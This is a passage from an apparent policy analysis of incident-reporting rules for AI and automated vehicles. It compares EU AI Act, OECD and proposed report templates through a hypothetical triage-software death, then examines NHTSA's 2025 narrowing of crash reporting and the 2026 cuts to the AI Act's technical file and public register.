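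The objection about scope is serious for general-purpose models. The final Code's definition of a near miss doesn't name specific events. A car running a stop sign is easy to recognise, but a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice might meet the definition every time a user ignores the advice, and the company usually can't tell when that happens. A workable duty would probably have to name specific events that a company can observe, such as a failed safeguard.

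The final Code kept near misses but reduced their role. When signatories report a serious incident, they must include any connected patterns they found in monitoring, which may consist of "individual or aggregate data on near misses". Totals take much less work to report than individual cases. In the triage example, a monthly total could have revealed the 744 lesser misrankings without 744 separate forms, provided the company looked for them. But the Code requires the data only after a serious incident, so they can help explain the harm but come too late to warn of it.

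### The template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues

Sidhu and colleagues drafted a form meant to fix several of these faults. They want companies to report in stages, with the first report covering only what a company can reasonably know by then. They also want the questions to be precise, the answers to allow for uncertainty, and the reports to be machine-readable. The authority would number each incident so that officials could connect the first report with later ones.

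The person reporting marks the start, detection and end dates as known, estimated or unknown. This idea comes from the 18-item scheme in AIID, which labels causes as "known" or "potential". The form defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning, which removes the ambiguity in the Commission's draft. It records causes through a written account and a list that includes data, the model, user behaviour and gaps in governance. It counts affected users and affected non-users separately.

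Seventeen items on the form have asterisks, which presumably means they are compulsory, compared with the OECD's seven. One of the 17, the submission date, is filled in automatically. Several others are names, dates or boxes to tick, and the company can answer "unknown" for the dates. The longer questions, such as those on the system's design, safeguards and connections with other software, have no asterisk. But if several systems contributed to an incident, the company has to repeat the section on the system for each one it knows of. Sidhu and colleagues call their proposals a starting point and report no trial of the form with companies or authorities, so its burden is unknown.

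### One death on two forms

Suppose the patient who died in the triage example was an 81-year-old with an infection, at one of the thirty hospitals that use the software only for ranking. The software gave her low priority on 14 March 2028, treatment began five hours late, and she died that night. The hospital told the company on 20 March, and the company sends its first report on 28 March, within the ten-day limit. The table shows what the company might enter on each form.

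| Question | Commission's draft form | OECD form |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Patient with infection ranked low; treatment five hours late; cause under investigation | The same, with a title and the hospital's letter attached |
| When? | Incident 14 March; detected 20 March; company knew it was reportable 21 March | 14 March (optional) |
| Which system? | Product name, EU database number, version 4.2 | Product name, version 4.2 (optional) |
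| How serious? | Death | Serious incident; physical harm; one death (number optional) |
| What was the AI's role? | No separate field | Contributing factor; overreliance |
| Who was affected? | Number of users: 0, or 1 if the company counts the patient | Other: patient (optional) |
| How widely is it used? | No field | Widespread deployment (optional) |
| What has the company done? | Told the hospital to recheck low rankings; next report expected 20 April | Mitigation (optional) |

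An official reading the Commission's form would know which product and version to examine, whom to call at the hospital and whether the company had met its deadline. The form would not show how much the nurses relied on the ranking or how many other hospitals use the software. It would include the version number but not the release date, so the official could not use it to connect the death with the January update. It would include the patient's age only if the company chose to add it.

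An analyst with a fully completed OECD form could group the death with other cases of overreliance in healthcare, including cases from other countries. The answer to the form's question about autonomy would also show that a person made the final decision. But the analyst would not know when the company found out, or whether this was its first report on the death, because the framework has no field for either. If the company answered only the compulsory questions, the analyst might have to find the product's name in the hospital's letter.

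Neither form would reveal that the software was misranking older patients in particular. The Commission's final report, which asks for root causes, might reveal this if the company compared results by age during its investigation. Sidhu and colleagues' form would help somewhat sooner, because it has an optional field for the release date and would count the patient as an affected non-user. But it doesn't ask how many patients the software had ranked. Of the templates compared here, only CSET's asks for the size of the exposed population. The OECD's refers to "widespread deployment" without giving a number.

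## What did US regulators cut from automated-vehicle crash reports, and what was lost?

NHTSA has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. In 2025, after reviewing four years of reports, it cut the requirements. The requirements come from a Standing General Order, a demand for information that binds only the companies it names. NHTSA issued the first version, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), on 29 June 2021 under federal road safety law, which lets the agency order anyone to file reports. The order went to 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

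NHTSA's older early-warning system was little help with this technology. The agency told OMB that companies reported only quarterly, could leave out a death unless someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had automated driving or driver assistance.

### From the first order to the third amendment

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued six weeks after the original order, replaced a PDF form with a web form but left the reporting duties unchanged. NHTSA first eased those duties in 2023. Until then, companies had to report a serious crash within one day and update the report on the tenth day, according to a law firm's summary, Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). These deadlines applied even when a crash counted as serious only because an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed.

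NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) gave companies five days to report these milder crashes and dropped the tenth-day update for them, but the form also got longer. The change log in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data files, lists new fields for hardware and software versions, federal exemptions, state or local permits, and any other company that should report the same crash.

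Late in 2024, Reuters reported that one of President-elect Donald Trump's transition teams had recommended scrapping the programme (Consumer Reports, *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, 2025). In January 2025, Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation that tests products, asked the incoming transport secretary to keep and improve the reports. Companies also complained to the agency in official comments, several of which described the one-day deadline as needlessly burdensome and a cause of inaccurate reports.

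NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), signed on 24 April and in force since 16 June, kept the crash-reporting programme but narrowed it.

| | Until 15 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Any involvement, even without contact: one day | Only if a vehicle strikes them: five days |
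| Tow-away with no other trigger, driver assistance | Five days | No report |
| Tow-away with no other trigger, automated driving | Five days | Five days |
| Less serious crash, automated driving | Every crash, monthly | Monthly, unless damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle hit the automated one |
| Updates | Any materially new information about any reported crash | Nine named fields, and only for crashes on the five-day track |
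| Month with nothing to report | Nil report | Nothing |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |

### Deadlines and paperwork

Companies had told NHTSA that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. The agency often didn't follow up for several days, and it found that most companies contacted it directly about particularly noteworthy crashes. Relaxing the deadline looks like the least damaging of the cuts. Officials still learn of crashes involving death or transport to hospital, though a few days later. They lose the guarantee of an early warning, because each company decides which crashes are noteworthy enough for a phone call.

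Dropping the tenth-day update can cause a longer delay. Suppose a passenger goes to hospital after a crash on 26 May and dies on 2 June, and the company learns of each event on the day it happens. Under the old rule, the company would have reported the death in its 5 June update. Now it has until 15 July, because updates are due in the middle of the following month.

The agency ended nil reports because companies had to file them even when they had no crashes to report. These reports confirmed that a company had no updates and had not had any of the less serious automated-driving crashes, but they did not cover the serious crashes on the faster tracks. A carmaker that sold only driver assistance was therefore confirming each month that it had no updates on old crashes, which gave officials almost no information about new ones. Officials did lose useful information about robotaxi companies.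 An empty month in the data could now mean that no reportable crash happened, that the company did not notice one or that it chose not to report one. Previously, a company that concealed a minor crash in an otherwise empty month also had to file a false statement.

Duplicate reports arose because a robotaxi can have a manufacturer, a software developer and an operator, all required to report crashes to NHTSA. The agency found that second and third reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion when officials did not realise that the crash had already been reported. Removing them makes crashes easier to count, but it also makes it harder to check one company's account against another's, and companies with different interests may describe the same crash differently. The exception for "materially different information" is meant to preserve that check, but a company can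 apply it only if it knows what the other company reported.

The nine fields that still require updates include injury severity, damage, the vehicle's movement before the crash and whether the automation was engaged. They do not include whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its makers designed the system. If a company reports that a robotaxi was within those conditions and later discovers that it was not, its duty to correct the report depends on how it reads the narrative field, which is one of the nine and covers everything before, during and after the crash. A cautious lawyer would probably send the update, but a company could argue that it doesn't have to because the operational design domain field isn't on the list.

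Companies no longer have to update their monthly reports on less serious crashes. The loss is limited because a company that later learns someone was taken to hospital must file a five-day report. But if engineers trace a minor collision to a software fault two months later, the company no longer has to add that to its report, so officials may not learn the cause.

### Crashes that no longer produce a report

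Consumer Reports called the end of the tow-away trigger for driver assistance the most notable change. A car that drifts out of its lane and hits a barrier may need a tow truck even though no air bag inflates and nobody goes to hospital. At a higher speed, the same failure could kill someone. NHTSA gave no separate reason for this cut. It explained more generally that it had kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations, and that automated driving warrants closer oversight because the system does all the driving.

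A better argument for the cut than the agency's is that tow-away reports were probably incomplete. Some carmakers receive an automatic signal when an air bag inflates, but they may hear about a tow truck only if the owner tells them. Dropping these reports might therefore lose less information than one would expect from the rule. But even incomplete reports can reveal a defect, and officials will now have to learn of these crashes from owners' complaints or the news.

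The narrower rule for pedestrians and cyclists has received less attention. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and a car using driver assistance swerves and hits a parked van. The old order required the carmaker to report the crash within a day because the pedestrian had influenced the driving. The new order requires a report only if somebody goes to hospital or an air bag inflates. If the car were a robotaxi, its company would still have to file a monthly report because the car had hit another vehicle.

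The $1,000 threshold affects only automated driving. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi, and it considers "fender bender" reports less likely to be useful. But the exemption also covers moving robotaxis. Suppose a software update made robotaxis brake for shadows, and 40 cars ran into the back of them at low speed, each causing a few hundred dollars of damage. Under the old order, officials would have received 40 reports within weeks. Now they would receive none until a collision exceeded the damage threshold or sent somebody to hospital. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, and relies on complaints and media reports to catch such cases, though a driver who has just run into the back of a robotaxi seems unlikely to complain to a federal agency.

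The threshold also excludes some injuries. NHTSA's reply to public comments, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), says that companies must still report severe cases, "such as when there is an injury or airbag deployment". But under the order, an injury alone triggers a report only if someone is taken to hospital. If another car gently hits a robotaxi and a passenger sees a doctor the next day for a sore neck, the company need not report the crash unless the damage exceeds $1,000. The old form had a "moderate" category for injuries that needed treatment but not hospital or emergency care.

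However, the cut is narrow. NHTSA still expects 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving, and 2,615 of them (48%) concern crashes too minor to require a report within five days.

### Which fields disappeared

The old form had far fewer questions than its data files had columns, which the guide to the files numbers up to 137. One question about the weather fills nine columns, and many other columns record only that an answer was unknown or confidential. NHTSA says it removed items that were "not safety critical", but its 2026 notice does not name them. A comparison of the old and new orders and the agency's data page suggests that it removed four items.

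| Field apparently removed | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Hardware version | Whether crashes clustered in vehicles with particular sensors or computers |
| Software version | Whether crashes followed a particular update |
| Whether the vehicle had an automated driving system | Whether a vehicle using driver assistance could also drive itself |
| Other companies that should report the crash | Whether one of them had failed to do so |

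The most important fields cut were the separate hardware and software versions. The new form replaces them with "automation feature version", which the order describes as a trade name or other designator. A company may enter a precise version number, but a trade name seems to be enough, and it can stay the same through dozens of software updates. So an official reading five reports about the same feature may not be able to tell whether all five crashes followed one update, as in the triage example, where the form had no space for a version. The agency told OMB that it needs monthly rather than quarterly reports partly because companies change these systems through over-the-air updates, which is also a reason to keep the software version field. The form had the two separate fields for only two years, and filling them in probably took a few seconds once a company had looked up the vehicle.

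Regulators dropped the question about other companies because they had ended duplicate reports, and most crashes now need only one. But each company must still make sure that somebody reports, and officials could have used the old answer to find out whom to ask if nobody did.

### Counting crashes before and after

Any difference in the number of reports before and after June 2025 reflects a combination of the new rules, fleet growth, better crash detection and any change in safety. NHTSA publishes the two periods in separate files. Its charts used to classify a crash by whether the vehicle had an automated driving system, but now classify it by the system engaged at the time, according to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* data page. NHTSA adds that companies sometimes confused the two technologies in earlier reports.

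The agency's yearly totals don't isolate the effect of the cuts either. It expects 3,704 first reports a year on driver assistance, which it says matches what it has received under the new rules, but it has not published what the figure would have been under the old ones. Its first forecast is also a poor baseline, because the agency made it before any company had reported. In NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), its emergency request to OMB, the agency expected 8,245 responses of all kinds a year, not far below the 9,574 it expects now.

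For driver assistance, an analyst could separate the two effects fairly well. The old form recorded deaths, injuries, air bag deployments, towing and what the vehicle hit, which is enough to identify most of the old reports that would still be required today. As an invented example, suppose companies reported 1,000 distinct crashes in the last year under the old order, including 150 that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed, and 1,020 in the first year under the new order. The raw total would rise by 2%, but comparable crashes would rise from 850 to 1,020, or 20%. If tow-only crashes grew at the same rate, about 180 of them would go unreported in the new year. The 20% increase would still combine the effect of larger fleets with any change in safety or crash detection.

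The same method doesn't work for the $1,000 threshold, because the old form recorded whether there was property damage but not how much. An analyst therefore can't reliably identify the old crashes that would now be exempt, but could make a rough guess from the narratives and recorded points of contact. NHTSA could have avoided this break in the data by adding a damage estimate to the form a year before it introduced the threshold.

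Neither file contains data on how many vehicles were in use or how far they travelled, so readers could not tell whether automated vehicles were crashing more often per mile, even with a perfect correction for the new triggers.

### What commenters asked for in 2026

NHTSA had to consult the public in 2026 to renew OMB's approval of the crash-report form. It received fourteen comments from eleven commenters. Most supported another three years of reporting. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, called the reporting order the only mechanism of its kind now operating. Others wanted the form to do more. Marsh (2026), writing for the company Robo Shepherd in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, asked for standard definitions, categories and metrics. NHTSA did not change the order.

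| Request | NHTSA's answer |
|---|---|
| Add total fleet mileage | The programme looks for defects and is not designed to compare companies; mileage would change its focus and burden |
| Add near misses and successful interventions by the automation | More burden, and inconsistent with the aim of streamlining |
| Classify operating conditions in more detail | Would complicate the form unnecessarily |
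| Add congestion, signal timing and similar data | Too much burden for their value in finding defects |
| Have outsiders verify reports | Partly beyond the scope of the form; would delay reports and add burden |
| Drop driver assistance from the order | These reports have informed numerous investigations |
| Count five business days instead of five calendar days | Five calendar days are enough, and companies can file early |
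| Change the rule that covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the automation was engaged | The period allows for handovers to the driver, and a change could make trends hard to compare |

NHTSA did not always side with industry. It rejected the carmakers' association's request to count deadlines in business days, and a request, probably from the same association, to drop driver-assistance systems from the reporting requirement. But most of the proposals it rejected would have given officials more information, and it cited burden against several of them without estimating the hours they would add.

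Reporting fleet mileage would take roughly 201 hours a year, about 1% of the current burden, if each of the 67 companies expected to report on automated driving spent 15 minutes a month on it, the time NHTSA once allowed for a nil report. Robotaxi operators presumably know how far their vehicles drive. Mileage is harder to report for driver assistance, because many cars don't transmit how far they travel with the system switched on. NHTSA could have asked only the automated-driving companies for mileage.

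Its objection about purpose is stronger, because a form designed to find defects doesn't have to be useful for ranking companies, and NHTSA warns on its data page against using raw counts that way. But the data are public, and readers cannot use them to check a company's claim that its vehicles crash less often than human drivers.

NHTSA defended the 30-second rule partly because changing it would disrupt comparisons over time. That reason is hard to reconcile with the 2025 amendment, which had changed three triggers at once a year earlier.

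### Can a follow-up question replace a field?

NHTSA's main defence of a short form is that officials can ask for anything else during an investigation, including mileage and the exact level of automation. This is convincing for a single suspicious crash, because the form records which evidence exists, such as video, police reports or vehicle data, so an investigator knows what to request. Requiring traffic-signal timing for thousands of crashes would make little sense when it might matter in only a handful.

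An official has to be suspicious before asking for more information, and NHTSA expects to spend only 15 minutes each on three quarters of the reports. Suppose five companies each report one collision in fog involving the same supplier's sensor. No single report would look unusual, so nothing would prompt an official to ask about the sensor. The pattern would appear only if the form asked about it and somebody sorted the reports by the answer.

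Near misses are a clearer loss, since there is no report to follow up. Missing mileage data is a partial loss, because an investigator can obtain one company's figure and calculate its crash rate, but needs its competitors' figures to judge whether the rate is high.

NHTSA defended the five-day deadline by telling OMB that later reporting would raise the risk of losing valuable information. The same risk applies to details that officials request months later. It is lower for robotaxi companies, which NHTSA expects to monitor all their crashes anyway, than for carmakers whose customers own the vehicles.

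The public also cannot send follow-up requests. If NHTSA obtains a software version during an investigation, it does not necessarily add it to the monthly data file, so researchers may not see it. The agency's argument holds for facts that matter in only a few crashes and that a company is sure to keep. It is weakest for software versions and mileage, which are useful mainly when every company supplies them.

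### Crashes that companies never hear about

The duty to report begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly to include lawsuits, customer complaints and news stories, even if unverified. But a company does not have to report a crash it never hears about.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board contacted the company. The board, which investigates transport accidents independently of NHTSA, found that Ford was already collecting vehicle data to evaluate BlueCruise but had not designed this collection to transmit crash data. The difference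 between a one-day and a five-day reporting deadline is small compared with these delays.

The rule also distorts comparisons between carmakers. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically report every air bag deployment will file more reports than one that waits for customers to call, so it may look more dangerous. NHTSA gives the same warning on its data page. Consumer Reports complained in 2025 that many companies "drastically underreported crashes" and that the new order did nothing about it.

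Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company with the technology to receive crash data or monitor its vehicles' performance to find and report crashes. That would have covered Ford. The requirement could be expensive, since some carmakers would have to build crash detection into systems designed for something else, and applying it only to companies with the technology might discourage others from installing it. NHTSA kept its definition and pointed out that notice can come from any source. This doesn't answer the objection, which concerns crashes the company never hears about. The agency also says it checks police reports, news stories and complaints for missing crashes, but has not said how many it finds.

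### What the public cannot read

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with two kinds of redaction. The first protects people's privacy. The files give the month of a crash but not the day, and they omit the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. Street addresses and coordinates may also be missing. To compensate, the agency assigns codes that show when two reports concern the same vehicle or the same crash. The codes preserve most of what a statistician needs, but the redactions still make it harder to match a report with a police record or a news story.

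The second kind protects business secrets. A company may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. These fields best explain a crash. With all three redacted, a reader might learn that a certain model hit a cyclist at 25 miles per hour on a dry road in daylight, but not which version of the automation was in use, whether it was designed for those conditions, or what the vehicle did.

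NHTSA officials still see everything, so in this case only outsiders lose information. When a company claims that text is confidential, NHTSA withholds it until the agency's chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid. In the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it considers confidential. Consumer Reports argued that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". NHTSA replied that federal law binds it, that it can't share the redacted text even with state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what it could release.

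One of the 2025 changes made it easier for companies to request confidentiality. A company used to need a separate request for each report, with a supporting letter and a certificate. It may now send a single request for all the reports it submits at the same time. This saves work for companies with legitimate secrets, but it also removes a reason to hesitate before claiming confidentiality.

### Expired approval and a planned regulation

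OMB last approved the form on 6 March 2023, for three years. NHTSA opened the 2026 consultation on 4 March, two days before that period ended, although the two rounds of comment take 90 days. In its notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the agency asked for an "extension" of a current approval. By 26 May it was asking for a "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between.

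A company that missed a deadline during the gap might have cited the lack of a valid control number as a defence against fines of up to $27,874 per day for each violation. Some companies evidently kept reporting, since the published data run to 15 May 2026.

The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the third amendment. The agency plans to turn it into a regulation, but its May notice gives no date. A regulation would not need reissuing every three years, and it could apply to every company of a certain type, whereas the order binds only the 106 on its current list. NHTSA has said that it will reconsider the 30-second rule as part of that work, and that a proposed regulation may let the public comment on who must report and what they must report.

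## What do the EU AI Act's high-risk annexes require, and what has been cut?

The EU shortened one of the AI Act's forms six days before companies were due to start filling it in, whereas NHTSA had four years of crash reports to consult before it cut its form. The EU's changes came in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation removed two fields from the public register of AI systems, let more companies use a simpler technical file, and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

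A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses, such as emergency triage. The European Commission's *Article 6* also covers AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Both kinds of system need a technical file, but the EU database covers only the uses in Annex III.

| Annex | What it describes | Length | Who can read it |
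|---|---|---|---|
| IV | How a high-risk system works and how its provider tested it | 9 headings, two of them with eight parts each | Authorities on request, and outside certifiers where the law requires one |
| VIII, Section A | A high-risk system on sale | 13 items | Everyone |
| VIII, Section B | A system in a listed use that its provider considers not high-risk | 7 items (9 in the 2024 act) | Everyone |
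| VIII, Section C | A public body's use of a high-risk system | 5 items | Everyone |
| IX | A test in real conditions before the system goes on sale | 5 items | Authorities, and the public only if the provider agrees |

Different rules apply to police, migration and border systems, whose entries the public cannot read.

### Annex IV: the technical file

An inspector would probably find the test records and accuracy figures the most useful parts of the file. Annex IV, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a provider to include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must also state how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people it is meant for, describe foreseeable health and discrimination risks, and record relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

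An inspector examining the triage software could therefore find out who signed the tests, what the January update changed, and whether the company had measured the software's accuracy for older patients. If the file had no accuracy figure for older patients, that would be evidence that the company had not measured it.

The company writes the entire file. It describes the system rather than events, so it would not show the eight serious injuries or how many patients the software had ranked. It includes a plan for monitoring the system after sale and a description of the training data, but not the monitoring results or the data themselves.

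In most cases no outsider checks the file before the product goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside certifiers. For hiring, credit or triage software, the first outsider to read the file may be an official who already suspects a problem.

Under the 2026 regulation, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now send their AI Act requests for documents to the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents from the company if necessary. The authority must respond without undue delay, but the rights bodies still depend on how quickly it acts. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. For most systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office replaces the national authorities as supervisor, and it can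 order a company to retain documents and explain how its system works. General-purpose models have separate documentation rules in Annexes XI and XII.

The regulation did not change the text of Annex IV, including a repetition. Two consecutive items ask for "a basic description of the user-interface provided to the deployer" (the organisation that uses the system). Deleting the repeated request would have saved companies a little work without depriving inspectors of any information.

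It did drop a planned compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies can fit the plan to their own organisation, but an official comparing two suppliers of triage software may find that they measure different things.

### Annex VIII: the register

A register entry is much more useful for identifying a product than for judging it. Two of the thirteen items for a high-risk system concern a certificate from an outside certifier, so they will be blank in most entries. Another is a copy of the declaration of conformity, in which the provider itself states that the system complies.

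The most informative item is the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must describe the system's accuracy and known limitations. A patient group could check whether the triage company had warned hospitals about errors with older people, but not whether the warning was adequate, because the tests behind it are in the technical file.

Section C covers use by public bodies. A public hospital must name itself, link to the provider's entry and summarise its assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, along with any data-protection assessment. Private organisations may register their use voluntarily, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph of the law) that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The same recital describes a free database that the public can search by keyword.

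### Annex IX: tests in real conditions

Companies may test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on sale. If they do, they register five items: an identification number, the names of the provider and the organisations taking part, a brief description of the system, a summary of the test plan, and information on any suspension or termination. *Annex II*, a copy of the 2024 lists from the civil-liberties group Statewatch, gives the five items in full.

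An inspector could learn from such an entry which hospitals were testing the triage software and whether anyone had stopped the test. The entry has no separate field for the number of patients involved, the results or any injuries. Some of this may be in the full test plan, which the company must submit to the market surveillance authority, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. Patients and journalists can see the entry only if the company consents.

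The 2026 regulation also lets companies run these tests under Article 60 on AI in products such as medical devices. But the heading of Annex IX and the description of the database in Article 71 still refer only to Annex III systems, so it is unclear where a company should register a product test.

The gap is wider for cars, aircraft and other products whose own safety laws largely replace the AI Act. Countries may now allow tests of AI in these products under national frameworks. The regulation requires these frameworks to include some of the conditions in Article 60, but registration isn't one of them. An authority has to agree to each test plan, but the regulation doesn't require a record that officials in other countries could search.

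### How a provider can exempt its own system

Some systems in listed uses are not high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk because it meets at least one of four conditions. These are that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or does only preparatory work for an assessment. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, calls profiling "an absolute bar" to the exemption. Profiling is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, so software that scores job applicants cannot qualify, however minor its role.

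The Commission drafted guidelines on these judgements and took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026. Gowling WLG, a law firm, notes that the final version won't be binding either.

A provider alone decides whether to claim the exemption, and it has a financial reason to do so, since by the Commission's estimates registration costs far less than complying with the high-risk rules.

If a provider wrongly decides that its system is not high-risk, most of the other ways to discover the mistake also disappear. The provider does not need a technical file, and public bodies do not have to register their use of the system. Article 73 does not require a report if the system injures someone, because the article covers only high-risk systems. The provider must still write down its reasons before sale and show them to national authorities on request, but officials can ask only about systems they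 know exist.

That leaves the register as the only routine source of information about these systems. Complaints and whistleblowers could also expose a misclassified system, but someone refused a job rarely knows which software screened the application, let alone how its provider classified it. Under Article 80 of the act, authorities checking providers' classifications are to take particular account of the information in the register.

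The register misses companies that wrongly believe their product falls outside Annex III, because they don't register it, and it may miss dishonest companies that choose not to register. It works best on companies that openly claim the exemption when it doesn't apply, whether they are stretching it or have made an honest mistake.

### The registration duty in three texts

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2), which would have ended the duty to register exempt systems. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the duty but shortened the form.

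| | 2024 act | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Regulation of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records its reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorities can request the record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider registers the system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Items in the entry | 9 | None | 7 |
| Which exemption the provider claims | In the entry | In the provider's record only | In the entry |
| Summary of the reasons | In the entry | In the provider's record only | In the provider's record only |
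| Countries where the system is on sale | In the entry | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The Commission justified abolishing registration for exempt systems by arguing that it would be "a disproportionate compliance burden" because these systems pose no significant risk. This reasoning is circular, because outsiders need the register to check whether a provider was right to conclude that its system poses no significant risk. Under the proposal, officials could still have demanded a provider's reasons, but they would no longer have had a list of the exempt systems.

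The European Parliament and Council took a different view of the register's value, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in their recital. But in the same recital they repeated the Commission's premise, that exempt systems pose no significant risk, to justify a shorter form.

Article 1(42) of the regulation deletes points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B. In the 2024 wording, point 7 required a short summary of why the provider considered its system not high-risk. Point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was on the market, in service or otherwise available. The European Commission's consolidated text keeps the old numbering, so the form now has points 1 to 6 and point 8. These cover three sets of contact details, the system's name, its purpose, the exemption claimed and whether the system is still on the market.

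The regulation doesn't estimate the savings from the two deletions. Commission staff had estimated that the whole entry would take 2.5 hours. If each of the nine items took equally long, leaving out two would save 33 minutes, or €22 per company, and about €33,000 across the 1,485 companies in the staff's estimate. A summary takes longer to write than an address, but the provider has already written the full assessment and would only have to condense it. The list of countries should take a minute or two.

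### What the deleted fields would have shown

Suppose the triage company also sells a tool that summarizes ambulance crews' notes for the nurse who ranks the patients. The company decides summarizing notes is preparatory work and registers the tool as exempt.

| Field | What the company might enter | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Condenses ambulance notes for emergency staff | Kept |
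| Exemption claimed | Preparatory task | Kept |
| Grounds (point 7) | The tool puts signs of urgency first, but a nurse sets the priority | Deleted |
| Status | On the market | Kept |
| Countries (point 9) | Italy, Portugal, Spain | Deleted |

The purpose and the exemption look consistent, so the shorter entry would give a reader little reason for concern. The grounds for the exemption would have shown that the tool determines which symptoms a nurse reads first. An expert might then have asked whether the tool was already evaluating the patient, which could count as profiling and rule out the exemption.

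Officials can still get the grounds for an exemption by requesting the full assessment, but they can no longer read hundreds of short explanations and pick out the weak ones. Unless they request every assessment, they must choose which providers to question based on the purpose and the exemption claimed. The register still lets them count how often providers claim each exemption, though not search for whether many rely on the same doubtful argument.

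The public loses more, because Article 6 gives only national authorities the right to request the assessment. A trade union worried about hiring software can learn that the maker claims the software does preparatory work, but not the reasons for that claim. The union could compare the entry with the company's advertising, which Secure Privacy describes as primary evidence of a system's purpose under the draft guidelines. This may work better for products with detailed public websites than for software sold through private negotiations.

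Losing the list of countries mainly affects national authorities. An official in Lisbon can no longer filter the register for exempt systems on sale in Portugal, and the provider's address doesn't help if the company is based in Italy. If Spanish officials find that the ambulance tool omits symptoms, the register doesn't show which other countries they should warn. They can ask the company, but officials in those countries wouldn't know they had a reason to ask.

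The register now contains no routine information about where exempt systems are sold or used. The form for high-risk systems still includes a list of countries, and public bodies that use those systems must register separately, but neither requirement applies to exempt systems.

Neither field collected any data, because the regulation took effect before the registration duty was due to start. Nobody can compare old entries with new ones, or test whether officials would have used the explanations. The argument for keeping the fields was based on what they were likely to show, while the argument for deleting them assumed a burden that had not been tested.

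### Police, migration and border systems

Article 49(4), as the European Commission reproduces it, hides police, migration and border entries from the public and shortens them for the few officials who can see them.

| Entry | Public version | Restricted version | What the restricted version omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | 13 items | 7 | Data used and operating logic, certificates, declaration of conformity, instructions, web link |
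| Exempt system | 7 items | 6 | Which exemption the provider claims |
| Public body's use | 5 items | 3 | Summaries of the rights and data-protection assessments |
| Test in real conditions | 5 items | 4 | Summary of the test plan |

The risk that suspects could exploit knowledge of police tools justifies withholding information from the public, but not from officials with access to the restricted section. When a police system is exempt, these officials cannot tell from its entry which of the four conditions the provider relied on, although naming one takes seconds. The 2024 act already left out the condition, along with the summary of grounds.

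The restricted version for exempt systems included the list of countries. Article 49(4) still names point 9 among the items to submit, although that point no longer exists. This looks like a drafting oversight, and it means authorities lose the list for police systems too.

Providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as water, energy or traffic networks, register them nationally rather than in the EU database. The rule for exempt systems has no such exception for infrastructure. Read literally, it requires a provider that considers its water-network software exempt to create a public entry, even though the same software would be registered only nationally if the provider accepted the high-risk label.

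### A simpler file for smaller companies

The 2024 act already let small and medium-sized companies provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. The Commission was to design the form for "small and microenterprises", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The 2026 regulation extends the option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category but have fewer than 750 employees. Any company that chooses this option must use the Commission's form, and outside certifiers must accept it.

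How much information this loses depends on the form, and the regulation sets no deadline for it. The law simplifies how companies present the required elements but leaves the list unchanged, so a good form could remove repetition and long descriptions while keeping the test results. A poor one might replace accuracy figures for each group of patients with a box confirming that the company had tested for bias. The Commission's estimate implied a saving of €2,000 per mid-cap company, which seems too large to come from layout changes alone.

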